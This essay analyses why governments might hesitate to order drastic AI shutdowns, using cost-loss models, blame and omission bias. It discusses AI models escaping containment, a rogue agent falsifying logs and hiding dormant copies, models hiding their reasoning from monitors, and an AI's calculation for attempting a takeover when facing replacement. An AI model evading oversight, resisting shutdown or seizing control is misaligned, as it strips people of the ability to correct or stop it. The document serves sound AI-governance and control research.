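# Why governments may hesitate to order an extreme AI shutdown, and whether lowering its cost would change that

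## What an extreme AI shutdown is and why leaders might not order one

An AI system runs on computers that need electricity and usually a network connection, so anyone who can cut these off can, in principle, stop the system. A shutdown measure is any step of this kind, from switching off one data centre to disconnecting a national network or part of a power grid. The most extreme measures would also disrupt hospitals, water pumps, payment systems and food deliveries, which depend on the same infrastructure. The harm to these services and the people who rely on them is the measure's collateral cost. A government that ordered an extreme shutdown would knowingly harm its own population to avert something it believed to be worse.

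The situation that might justify such an order is called loss of control. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, limits the term to cases in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. Ross Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts that definition in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. Others use looser definitions, and Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, found no consensus when they compared them. They sorted the scenarios into three degrees: deviation (some harm, fairly easy to contain), bounded loss of control (great damage, containable at great cost) and strict loss of control (permanent, as in human extinction). A drastic shutdown fits bounded loss of control, because it would be out of proportion to a deviation and too late for strict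 loss of control. Stix and colleagues also warn that a vague definition encourages people to raise false alarms over lesser events, which would make a leader's job harder when a serious warning came.

Governments are discussing shutdowns now because AI systems have begun to escape the environments their makers meant to keep them in. In July 2026, OpenAI said that models it was testing had left their test environment and hacked another company (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment*, 2026). That same week, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). But the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September (Hale, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, 2026).

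### Six ways to stop a system

Cutting the power is the last of many options. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), a group led from Brown University, arranged the options as a six-rung ladder. In their scheme, the developer is the company that made the model, and the deployer is the company that puts it to use.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | How it can fail |
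|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection and monitoring | Developer, deployer | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntary disconnection from the network; cancelling the system's credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The system holds accounts or credentials that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on machines outside the developer's control |
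| 4 | Shutting down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Compelled disconnection from the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, operators of shared data centres | Many private parties must act, and one missed path is a problem |
| 6 | Disconnection from the power grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system uses computers abroad |

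Up to the fourth rung, private firms act on their own equipment. Beyond it, someone has to make others act. Colgan and colleagues call the sixth rung the least precise and the costliest. A developer who withdraws a model stops only that model, but an operator who closes a building stops every customer's work in it, and a utility that cuts power to a section of the grid stops whatever else draws current from it. The target may even be the last to lose power. Colgan and colleagues report that in two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup supply.

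The ladder is slightly simplified, because most of its rungs can be applied narrowly or broadly. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), writing with colleagues at Georgetown University, point out in *AI Kill Switches* that one can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre, and block one internet address or many. The broader the cut, the more collateral damage it may do. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, made a similar distinction in an interview for Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (September 2026). He said that a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" and would probably have been enough for the incidents so far, but that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible.

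Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why a response might reach the sixth rung. The developer may be unwilling to act, or unable to. The system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. In their example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a rented data centre. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while feeding the firm falsified logs. The licence gives the original developer no way to switch the agent off. Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose an example that doesn't require a superintelligence, because they reason that officials might override legal and organisational obstacles anyway in a civilisational emergency. They add that a capable system could cause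 all four failures on purpose by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people who would otherwise stop it. They concede that a shutdown is unlikely to work against an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than anyone can find it and issue an order.

### Three classes of containment

Gruetzemacher classifies the same range of measures by how much of society's infrastructure they shut down. All of them aim at containment, which means halting the AI system's spread and activity without necessarily removing it.

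Class 0 covers anything up to the disruption of a single facility, such as closer monitoring or the isolation of one system. Class 1 covers serious restrictions on infrastructure, such as shutting down whole groups of computers or cloud regions, breaking up networks, and recalling autonomous robots. Class 2 is the widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power and industrial production. Gruetzemacher expects Class 2 measures to affect billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water, and would reserve them for when humanity is about to lose power over its own affairs. As a rule of thumb, the damage that justifies a class of measures should be roughly the same order of magnitude as the damage those measures would do.

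These classes do not correspond to the rungs of the ladder. Cutting the power to one isolated data centre is on the top rung, but it is still a Class 0 measure. The hard decisions, and the ones that deserve the word "extreme", are in Class 2 and the upper part of Class 1. Authorities may also have few intermediate cases to practise on. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident too big for one data centre would probably involve many copies or cooperating systems, so few cases would call for shutting down two or three sites rather than one or a great many.

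AI incidents can also be divided into accidental and adversarial ones. In an accidental incident, no AI system is trying to escape human control. For example, many AI systems might interact too fast for humans to supervise and together drain a market of cash or a grid of energy. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers for such incidents, meaning automatic cutoffs that people install in advance and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when readings leave the safe range. In an adversarial incident, an AI system intentionally undermines human control and adapts to its opponents' actions. A system that acts outside human control and works against attempts to stop it is called a rogue AI. For adversarial incidents, Gruetzemacher recommends escalation, a series of deliberate and increasingly severe steps.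 Each step needs approval at a higher level than the one before and stays in force until the authorities have verified that the threat is gone.

That last condition makes an adversarial shutdown much worse to contemplate than a trading halt. Gruetzemacher argues that if the power comes back while a copy of the system survives somewhere, the original threat returns. A rogue AI might have hidden dormant copies on household devices, ready to restart when the power does. A leader who orders the shutdown therefore cannot say how long it will last, and most of the harm depends on its length. Class 2 measures also require verification with extremely high confidence, which Gruetzemacher admits may be unlikely to come quickly.

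### The claim that lower costs make leaders bolder

Gruetzemacher's central claim is that if leaders know that emergency shutdowns will do manageable harm, or that institutions are ready to go on governing afterwards, "they are more likely to authorize them when necessary". Reducing the collateral harm therefore indirectly reduces the risk of catastrophe from AI. That harm can be reduced through resilience, which is society's ability to keep people alive and governed while infrastructure is down. Gruetzemacher would start with food, where research on feeding people through catastrophes already exists, and also names medicines and backup power. Resilience might also deter an AI system from trying to take control, because a threat to shut it down is more credible if the country could survive the shutdown.

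Gruetzemacher limits the claim to adversarial incidents, arguing that circuit-breakers trip automatically and need nobody's permission. That limit seems too simple, because cost could also make people hesitate over circuit-breakers. Gruetzemacher's own list of them includes emergency shutdowns by regulators and simultaneous shutdowns across several countries, which some official has to order. Even an automatic breaker needs someone to choose its setting beforehand, and that person may be afraid to make it sensitive if a trip would be ruinous.

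The words "when necessary" also matter, because lowering the cost of a shutdown makes it easier to order whether or not it is needed. It lowers the action threshold, which is the probability of a real threat above which ordering a shutdown is better than not ordering one. That should reduce missed alarms, in which a government responds late or not at all to a real threat, but it could also increase false alarms, in which a government takes a drastic measure against a threat that was never real.

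The claim is plausible, but it holds only if preparation meaningfully reduces the harm, leaders know and believe this during a crisis, and the harm was what was stopping them. Gruetzemacher cites work on food supply that bears on the effects of preparation. The paper offers only reasoning about how leaders would behave, with no experiment or study of past decisions. It also does not cover detection or verification, so it does not address leaders who would accept the harm but do not believe the warning.

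### Earlier versions of the worry

This idea predates Gruetzemacher's paper, and an early version concerned companies. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) examined how AI developers might restrict or withdraw a model after release. It had only two withdrawals to draw on. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours for toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a language model that made things up, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues feared that companies would become less willing to pull a model once it was built into many applications, because customers, shareholders and possibly even regulators would press them to keep it running. A cautious company would also lose business to a less cautious one.

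Their remedy resembles the one Gruetzemacher later proposed. They suggested narrower restrictions, such as a cap on use or a list of essential customers who keep their access, together with fallbacks such as an older version of the model. These measures were meant to reduce the harm to users and so make it easier to act early. The evidence is thin, since it consists of two easy withdrawals and an inference about harder ones that had not yet happened. But the incentive they describe remains. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned" to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because shutting a system down has competitive and operational costs.

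*Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, compares an AI shutdown to the OpenAI board's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days, which the essay treats as proof that pressure can make people reverse an emergency decision. The dismissal had endangered a share sale that reportedly valued the company at $86 billion and was about to bring senior employees large payouts. An AI shutdown would likewise harm particular people who know what they are losing, while its benefit, a somewhat smaller chance of an unknown disaster, would be spread over everyone on Earth. The person who ordered the shutdown would also struggle to prove afterwards that it was right. The essay points out that if NASA had postponed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, there would have been no explosion to show that the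 cold was dangerous.

One reader objected in the comments that the analogy supports the opposite conclusion. The board did remove Altman, the reader wrote, and kept some support until it became clear that it had no convincing reason to offer; switching off an AI would also work, given an actual reason. The essay acknowledges that the board never gave a compelling explanation. Cost and doubt were both present, so the episode can't show which one accounts for the outcome. The essay's proposals also mix the two. It calls for an independent authority, clear criteria, and a shutdown procedure that people have built and rehearsed. Only its advice to keep advanced AI out of critical systems, and to avoid dependence on any single design, would make stopping less costly.

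### What might hold a leader back

Cost, then, is one candidate among several. A leader who fails to order a necessary shutdown might have any of these reasons:

- Collateral cost. The leader believes the warning and expects the shutdown to work, but thinks it would do too much harm. Resilience acts directly on this reason and at most indirectly on the others.
- Doubt about the threat. The leader cannot tell a rogue AI from a software fault, a human hacker or an excitable adviser. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider it possible that world leaders will take no substantial steps until AI is very advanced and has already done substantial harm.
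- Doubt that a shutdown would work. Barnett and colleagues regard a system confined to data centres as relatively simple to stop. They are unsure whether anyone could stop one that had spread widely across personal computers. In that case a government would be accepting certain harm for an uncertain result.
- Blame. The blame cost is the political or career penalty a leader expects for a decision, as distinct from the harm to society. It can be high even when the harm is low, above all if the threat never becomes visible to the public.
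- Missing plans. The leader is willing, and nobody can say what exactly to switch off. Feldgoise and colleagues list what an order has to settle: where the incident comes from, which least disruptive measure would halt it, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.
- Missing authority. The leader may have no legal power to give the order, or may not know who does. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would pull the trigger, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

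Each of these reasons should produce different evidence. Suppose two leaders receive equally good warnings, but one has a measure available that would do much less collateral damage. If collateral damage is the obstacle, that leader should act sooner. If the obstacle is doubt about the threat, both may wait until it has caused visible harm. Fear of blame should weaken under a pre-set trigger, a condition fixed in advance that starts the measure automatically or by standing order, because nobody has to make the decision alone. Missing plans or missing authority would cause delays after a leader had decided to act.

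The reasons also affect one another, which will make them harder to tell apart. Someone who expects a shutdown to kill thousands will want far better proof of the danger than someone who expects a bad week, so part of what looks like doubt about the warning may be concern about the harm a shutdown would do. To that extent, resilience could shorten the wait for proof, but it would not sway a leader who simply thinks the warning is wrong.

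## Theory: how likely a threat must be before a shutdown is worth its cost

How much proof a leader should want before ordering a shutdown depends on how much harm the shutdown would do and how much it would prevent. Meteorologists use a simple model for this kind of choice, called the cost-loss model. Someone who hears that a storm may be coming can pay a cost, C, to protect against it, or do nothing and risk a larger loss, L. The cost is the same whether or not the storm arrives. They should pay for protection if the probability of the storm is greater than C divided by L, a rule that *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather* (Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues, 2021) traces to a 1952 paper by Thompson. For example, a shopkeeper who can spend $100 on shutters to save $1,000 of stock should put them up whenever the chance of a storm is above 10%.

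Thompson assumed that protection prevents the whole loss. In 1976 Murphy extended the model to protection that prevents only part of it. That suits an AI shutdown better, because some damage will come before the order and some copies of the system may survive it. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, and e the share of L that a shutdown would avert. A leader who does nothing expects to lose pL. A leader who orders the shutdown pays C for certain and still expects to lose (1 − e)pL. Ordering it is the better choice when

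p > C / (eL)

and the fraction on the right is the action threshold.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system outside human control would do 100 units of harm, and that a shutdown would prevent half of this but do 20 units of harm itself. The threshold is 20/50, or 40%. If preparation reduced the harm of the shutdown to 5 units, the threshold would fall to 10%. A leader who thought the threat 25% likely would be right to hold back in the first case and to act in the second. This is Gruetzemacher's claim in its simplest form, and the arithmetic is correct.

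Doubt about whether a shutdown would work lowers e, and halving e raises the threshold as much as doubling C. A government could therefore spend heavily on food stocks and backup power to reduce C, yet fail to lower the threshold if it also became harder to find all the copies of the system.

A 40% threshold is high by the standards of weather forecasting. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, puts typical ratios of cost to loss for severe weather at about 0.01 to 0.2. The example's ratio of 20 to 100, or 0.2, is at the top of that range, and the threshold is twice the ratio because the shutdown averts only half the loss. But L could be far larger than 100. If the threat were human extinction, scored at 10,000 on the same scale, the threshold would fall to 0.4%.

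That result counts against Gruetzemacher's condition that Class 2 measures, the most drastic, need extremely high-confidence verification. The model supports the condition only if the shutdown would do nearly as much harm as it would prevent, and Class 2 is meant for threats that would do far more harm than a shutdown. A better defence of the condition is that nobody can tell a probability of 0.4% from one of 0.04%, so a government that acted on such odds would act on almost any rumour. The law article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) favours special precautions against catastrophe, partly because people fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. It also relies on the distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. The formula needs a value of p, and in the worst cases a leader may not have one reliable enough to use.

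Not everyone who faces such a choice follows the rule, either. Howard and colleagues asked nearly 500 firms in and around Dallas and Fort Worth how they would respond to different tornado forecasts. At a 25% chance of a tornado, 19% said they would take costly protective action. The share rose to 51% at a 50% chance, 64% at a 75% chance and 84% at certainty. This pattern is consistent with each firm having its own threshold. But the firms were only stating their intentions, and the researchers used the cost-loss rule to infer what the firms stood to lose, so the survey can't show that the firms were applying the rule.

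### When the threat grows while leaders wait

A real decision of this kind takes days, and p and e both change during that time. Suppose, again for illustration, that a leader starts out 5% sure the threat is real, and that this probability doubles every day as evidence comes in. The AI system is spreading, so the share of the loss that a shutdown could avert starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.1 a day.

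| Day | Belief that the threat is real | Share of loss a shutdown averts | Threshold if C = 20 | Threshold if C = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.5 | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.4 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.3 | 67% | 17% |
| 3 | 40% | 0.2 | 100% | 25% |
| 4 | 80% | 0.1 | over 100% | 50% |

With the expensive shutdown, the leader's belief that disaster is coming never reaches the threshold, so waiting is the right choice every day. By day 4 the leader is 80% sure of disaster, but stopping it is no longer worth the cost of the shutdown. With the cheap shutdown, the leader's belief passes the threshold on day 2.

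So a lower cost can make the difference between acting and never acting, but only if it is low enough. In this example, halving the cost from 20 to 10 would change nothing, because acting isn't worthwhile on any day unless C is below 8. If e fell by 0.2 a day instead of 0.1, C would have to be below 3. Partial preparation could easily leave a leader as reluctant as before.

Passing the threshold means only that acting now is better than never acting. It might be better still to wait a day and find out more. Regnier and Harr, in *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, make this point about hurricanes, for which officials get a new forecast every six hours. In their model, officials choose whether to protect now or wait, instead of whether to protect at all. The rule is then to prepare if C is less than pL minus the value of waiting, and the model includes a penalty for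 delay because late preparations cost more. In *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall* (2006), they estimate that planning for future forecasts would save up to 8% in examples for Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas.

Economists call the benefit of delaying an irreversible decision to learn more its quasi-option value. According to the OECD chapter *Quasi-option value*, delay has this value only if the missing information can turn up, and both acting and delaying may have irreversible effects. Its example is global warming, where money spent on prevention can't be recovered, but warming can't be reversed either. The same is true of an AI emergency. Deaths from a power cut caused by a shutdown can't be undone, and a system that has copied itself onto thousands of machines may be impossible to remove.

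The table can be used to compare the benefit of waiting for more evidence with the harm from delay. It follows the unlucky case, in which suspicion keeps growing. A leader can't count on that on day 0, since anyone who knew they would be 80% sure on day 4 should already be 80% sure. Suppose instead that each day's evidence is equally likely to double the leader's belief that the threat is real or to clear the system completely. On day 2, with C at 5, waiting a day gives a 50% chance of avoiding a needless shutdown, which is worth 2.5 units. But if the threat is real, the delay means averting 10 fewer units of harm. At a probability of 20%, that is an expected loss of 2 units, so waiting is slightly better. If the probability rises to 40% on day 3, the expected loss from waiting another day is 4 units, which exceeds the 2.5-unit benefit, so the leader should act.

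Lowering C therefore helps in a second way, by weakening the reason to wait for more evidence. If C is 20, an even chance of avoiding the shutdown is worth 10 units, which is a strong reason to wait. If C is 5, the same chance is worth only 2.5 units. Waiting may also be less informative than it is for hurricanes, because an AI system, unlike a storm, could hide its activity. If it does, the leader may learn very little from a quiet day.

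Besides acting or waiting, a government can take a smaller step that keeps the shutdown useful for longer. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* recommends roughly this for irreversible harms that regulators know little about, saying they should buy an "option" to prevent the harm later. For a rogue AI, the option might be to isolate some networks and slow the spread. If that kept e at 0.5, then in the example, belief would reach the 40% threshold on day 3 and be far above it on day 4, even with the expensive shutdown. A government that can't make a shutdown cheap might get the same result by keeping it useful for longer.

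### Why damage so far is a late signal

Gruetzemacher's rule of thumb, which matches the damage from an incident to the damage the measures would do, looks easier to apply because it does not need a probability, but "damage" could mean two things. If it means the harm that a shutdown would still prevent, allowing for the chance that the threat isn't real, the rule is the same as the cost-loss rule. Some of Gruetzemacher's wording fits that reading. For example, Class 2 measures require the threat to exceed the near-certain cost of shutting infrastructure down. But Gruetzemacher also describes a damage threshold for each incident, with measures warranted when "societal damage exceeds it", which suggests that "damage" means the harm already done.

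Counting only past harm works badly when a threat grows fast. Suppose an incident has done 1 unit of damage on day 0, and the total doubles every day until it reaches 100. If a shutdown costs 20, the rule permits it after about 4.3 days, when the damage reaches 20. Officials then have only 2.3 days to give the order, reach the operators and carry it out before the damage is complete. If this takes three days, the shutdown comes too late. A leader who was 50% sure on day 1 that the damage would keep doubling could have acted then, with only 2 units of harm done, because 50% is above the 40% threshold.

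Lowering the cost of a shutdown makes even this rule less dangerous. At a cost of 5, the rule permits action after 2.3 days and leaves 4.3 days. The rule still fails completely against a system that does no visible harm while it spreads, and a capable rogue AI would presumably try to spread that way.

The rule can also trigger a shutdown that isn't worth its cost. Suppose a malicious program has done 30 units of damage and will do only 2 more. The past damage exceeds the 20-unit cost of a shutdown, but the shutdown would prevent at most 2 units of harm. Past damage is useful as evidence of future damage, but it isn't itself a reason to act, since no shutdown can undo it.

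### What blame does to the threshold

So far the leader has cared only about harm to society. Now add the blame cost. Let F be the penalty that a leader expects for a false alarm, and G the penalty for a disaster that follows inaction, both on the same scale as the other harms. An unnecessary shutdown then costs the leader C + F. Failing to order a necessary one costs eL + G − C more than ordering it would have. The leader's threshold is the first of these divided by the sum of the two, which simplifies to

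(C + F) / (eL + G + F)

The same reasoning applies wherever the two kinds of mistake have different costs. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a paper on allocating donated kidneys, gives the general threshold as 1/(1 + β), which depends only on β, the ratio of the cost of a false negative to the cost of a false positive.

With L at 100, e at 0.5 and G at 0, illustrative values of C and F give these thresholds:

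| Harm done by the shutdown (C) | Blame for a false alarm (F) | Leader's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 57% |
| 20 | 5 | 45% |
| 5 | 20 | 36% |
| 5 | 5 | 18% |
| 0 | 20 | 29% |

The last row shows most clearly why resilience may not be enough. Even if the shutdown did no harm at all, this leader would want to be 29% sure that the threat was real before ordering it. In practice C and F are probably linked, because voters have less to punish if a false alarm inconveniences them for an afternoon than if it leaves them without water for a week. If so, resilience would lower both. But the link could be weak if people mainly resent the panic or the apparent incompetence.

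Blame for inaction lowers the threshold. In the first row, G would have to be 30 to bring the threshold back down to the 40% that is best for society. It may not be that high, because people tend to judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, which psychologists call omission bias. As the Challenger example suggests, a leader may also expect blame for a shutdown that was needed. If the leader expects the full penalty of 20 whether or not the threat was real, the threshold rises to 80%.

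Pilots rarely abandon an unstable landing approach, even though doing so costs little and the rules require it. When an aircraft is coming in too fast, too high or otherwise unstable, the crew must break off the landing and try again, a manoeuvre known as a go-around. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on halting AI agents, reports that only about 3% of unstable approaches end in one. It calls this a "decision failure", since crews have both the means and the duty to stop but don't decide to. Pilots may continue because they know that most unstable approaches end in a normal landing, so their p is small, but the airlines knew that too when they set the rule. A low C therefore doesn't guarantee that people will act, even when their employer has told them to.

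### Whether a credible shutdown would deter an AI

The model gives some support to Gruetzemacher's suggestion that resilience would also deter AI systems from trying to take control. If a government won't order a shutdown until it is 40% sure of a threat, a system that understands this can do a lot openly before it risks being shut down. It could do much less if the threshold were 10%.

However, deterrence only works on something that would rather not be shut down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), a philosophical paper, finds that the usual arguments for expecting advanced AI agents to resist shutdown need substantial additional assumptions and evidence. If an AI system were indifferent to being switched off, the threat would have no effect on it, though it would presumably also resist less. In *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet of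 Los Alamos National Laboratory expect a powerful rogue AI to have different motivations from human adversaries and think that it "might be impossible to deter or threaten".

Even an AI system that wanted to keep running might have little to lose by attempting a takeover. Suppose it values taking control at 100, continuing to work as it does now at 60, and being shut down at 0. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60%, and a credible shutdown could well lower the chance below that. Now suppose its developer plans to replace it next month, so continuing is worth only 5. A 6% chance of success is then enough to justify an attempt. Gruetzemacher concedes that systems that know they will soon be replaced may take significant risks, and developers often replace their models.

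The threat of a shutdown might also change how an AI system misbehaves without changing whether it does. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) compare theories of crime with 18 incidents involving AI agents. One idea they find useful is restrictive deterrence, in which offenders respond to the risk of punishment by adjusting their methods. Their parallel comes from experiments in which developers penalised AI models for the content of their visible reasoning, which then became harder to monitor. The parallel is loose, because a penalty in training differs from a threat to cut the power. But if the threat of a shutdown led a rogue AI to hide better and spread further before it did anything noticeable, p would rise more slowly and e would be lower by the time anyone acted, which could make the leader's decision harder.

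For these reasons, deterrence is a weak argument for resilience. A shutdown that works reduces the chance of a successful takeover whether or not the prospect of it deters the AI system, so this benefit doesn't depend on guesses about the system's goals.

### Cheaper shutdowns and false alarms

Lowering the cost of shutdowns would lead to more false alarms, which is the obvious objection to doing so. At a threshold of 10%, as many as nine shutdowns in ten could be needless, but that does not in itself make the threshold a mistake. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith calculate the threshold for Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers who run up the hill for an hour lose $60 of work, and the three sheep they might save are worth $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf once the probability of a wolf reaches 10%, and the villagers should accept that up to 90% of his alarms will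 be false.

Officials who order hurricane evacuations face similar proportions. *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* estimates that if they accept no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, and over 90% in some places. More false alarms are tolerable when stopping and restarting costs less. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of when to halt AI-controlled robots, calculates a break-even false-alarm rate by dividing what early stops save by the extra cost of stopping a robot that was doing fine.

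Lowering the cost of a shutdown can't make a leader who counts every cost correctly do worse, because the leader can keep the old threshold and any shutdown will do less harm. But a leader who underestimates the cost may order a shutdown that does more harm than it prevents. If a leader believes that C is 5 when it is really 20, a threat with a probability of 15% will seem worth acting on, even though the shutdown would avert 7.5 units of expected harm and cause 20. An optimistic report on the nation's food reserves could lead to this kind of underestimate.

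Calculations can easily leave out lost trust. Calvo's *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* describes a recent economic model that tries to include it by adding injuries, evacuations and the long-term consequences of forecast errors to the usual damage figures. Roulston and Smith examine what happens when people stop responding to warnings after too many false alarms. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.01, forecasters following the ordinary rule would warn at a probability of 1%. If the public is moderately intolerant of false alarms and likely events are common, the best threshold is about 30%, and using it cuts average costs by more than half. The gain shrinks to under 5% when strong warnings are rare and the public is very intolerant, because people then ignore almost all warnings.

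This applies only partly to an AI shutdown. A utility can open a circuit breaker whether or not the public believes the warning. But a broad disconnection from the network requires many private companies to act. After two false alarms, some of their managers will want to see the evidence first, and each one who hesitates lowers e.

Shutdowns are harder to justify when real threats are rare. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives a condition that any warning system must meet for following its warnings to be better, on average, than never acting. Under this condition, if one suspicious incident in a thousand is a real loss of control and the threshold is 40%, the detector must be at least 666 times as likely to sound for a real threat as for a harmless incident. With a threshold of 10%, 111 times is enough. Cheaper shutdowns therefore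 make a mediocre detector more useful, but 111 to 1 is still a demanding standard for a system that nobody has tried on a real case.

Minimising the average loss may be the wrong goal, though, because governments care more about avoiding a ruinous year than about the average year. Stephenson shows that this justifies more false alarms. In his main example, the warning system with the lowest average loss sounds on 8% of the occasions when nothing is wrong, while the one that keeps the largest losses as small as possible sounds on 23%.

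Preparing for a faster or more precisely targeted shutdown would reduce both false alarms and costs. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) finds that where officials must decide on an evacuation two or three days ahead, each six hours they can cut from that lead time can reduce the false-alarm rate by more than 10%, because they can wait for a better forecast. A government that could carry out a shutdown in an hour could likewise wait longer than one that needed three days. In 2007 the US National Weather Service began to issue tornado warnings for the path of a storm instead of for whole counties, and Howard and colleagues report that this alone cut the implicit cost of the warnings by 56%. The change made no one more resilient, but it disturbed fewer people who were not in danger.

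### When resilience also reduces the loss

The other objection is that resilience might leave the threshold unchanged. Food stocks and backup generators would help people through a shutdown, but they would also help if a rogue AI attacked the power grid. If preparation halves both C, from 20 to 10, and L, from 100 to 50, the threshold is still 40% (10/25).

The objection holds only if C and L fall in the same proportion. If preparation instead takes 15 units off each, C falls to 5 and L to 85, and the threshold drops to about 12%. Whether C and L fall in proportion depends on the threat. If the worst the AI system could do is cause a long blackout, the shutdown and the threat would do much the same harm, and preparation should reduce both together. If the system could take permanent control of a country or kill most of its people, a store of grain would reduce C but hardly affect L. Resilience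 might also raise e, because a country that runs out of insulin in the second week may have to switch everything back on before the threat is gone. If holding out longer raised e from 0.5 to 0.8, the threshold would fall from 40% to 25% even with no change in C.

Blame complicates this too. Halving both C and L for the leader whose threshold was 57%, with F at 20 and G at 0, raises that threshold to 67%. The disaster and the shutdown would each do less harm, but the penalty for a false alarm would stay the same and would now dominate the decision. The leader would be more reluctant to act, even though the country would be safer overall because it would lose less whatever happened.

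## Experiments and election data: the incentives to wait

In the calculations so far, a death caused by a shutdown counts as much as a death caused by a rogue AI. But many people have an omission bias, meaning they judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from not acting. A leader who had this bias, or who answered to voters who had it, would want more proof before ordering a shutdown than the cost-loss rule requires.

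### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked people to imagine a flu that kills 10 in every 10,000 young children, and a vaccine that prevents the flu completely but sometimes has fatal side effects. Participants gave the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Anyone who wanted only to give the child the best chance of living should have accepted up to 9 in 10,000. In an experiment with 20 people, the average answer was about 5.5. When the same people considered a law requiring vaccination for all children, the average was 5.8, which was not significantly different.

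The participants also cared about how the children died. In one version, the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed, so any vaccinated children who died were dying of flu. The average limit then rose from 5.5 to about 7. This rise is good evidence of omission bias, because only the cause of death had changed. The gap between 7 and 9 needs another explanation, such as a general dislike of vaccines or confusion about the question.

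A rough calculation shows how this bias could affect a shutdown decision. Someone who accepts at most 5.5 deaths from a vaccine to prevent 10 from flu is treating a death they cause as about 1.8 times as bad as one they allow. In the earlier example, a shutdown did 20 units of harm and would avert 50 if the threat was real, so the threshold for ordering it was a 40% chance that the threat was real. For a leader who counts the shutdown's harm 1.8 times, the threshold rises to 73%. If preparation cuts that harm to 5 units, the biased leader's threshold falls to 18%, compared with 10% for an unbiased leader.

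A sample of 20 people is too small to give a reliable multiplier, but the calculation supports Gruetzemacher's claim in one respect. Omission bias gives extra weight to the harm a shutdown does, so it has less effect when the shutdown does less harm. Resilience should therefore reduce this kind of reluctance.

Missing information made people even more reluctant to vaccinate. In another version, 100 of every 10,000 children were susceptible to the vaccine's side effects, and no test could identify them. The overall risk was unchanged, but the average limit for vaccinating one's own child fell to about 4.4. It fell to 3.2 when people were also told that susceptibility depended on the level of a chemical in the body. Telling people about a group susceptible to the flu had no significant effect. Ritov and Baron suggest that people want to find out the missing fact before they act, even when they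 know they can't.

These participants would never learn the missing fact, so they gained nothing by holding back. A leader might also hold back if told that some hospitals have faulty generators and that nobody knows which. Inspecting the generators in advance would remove that reason to hesitate, even if the inspectors found as many faults as expected.

Ritov and Baron write that most of their participants did not show the bias, although a substantial minority did. They also cite earlier work in which people in positions of responsibility showed the opposite bias, which makes it risky to apply the result to a head of government. But in another experiment they describe, participants chose between a disease with a 20% chance of death and a treatment with a 15% chance, and it made no difference whether they decided as a patient, a doctor or a public-health official. In 13% of cases, people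 refused the treatment because they did not want to be responsible for causing deaths.

Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether the vaccination studies show either an omission or a bias. The broader evidence suggests a real effect of uncertain size. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a meta-analysis of 49 results from 21 samples, found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations, which is moderate by the usual conventions. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true effect could be slight or large. There were some signs that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones, but the effect remained after most corrections for this.

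The meta-analysis found that omission bias affects judgements of morality and blame more strongly than it affects decisions. If that holds for emergencies, the bias may influence leaders mainly through the blame they expect. A president might be willing to accept deaths from a shutdown to prevent more deaths, yet expect the public and the courts to be less forgiving.

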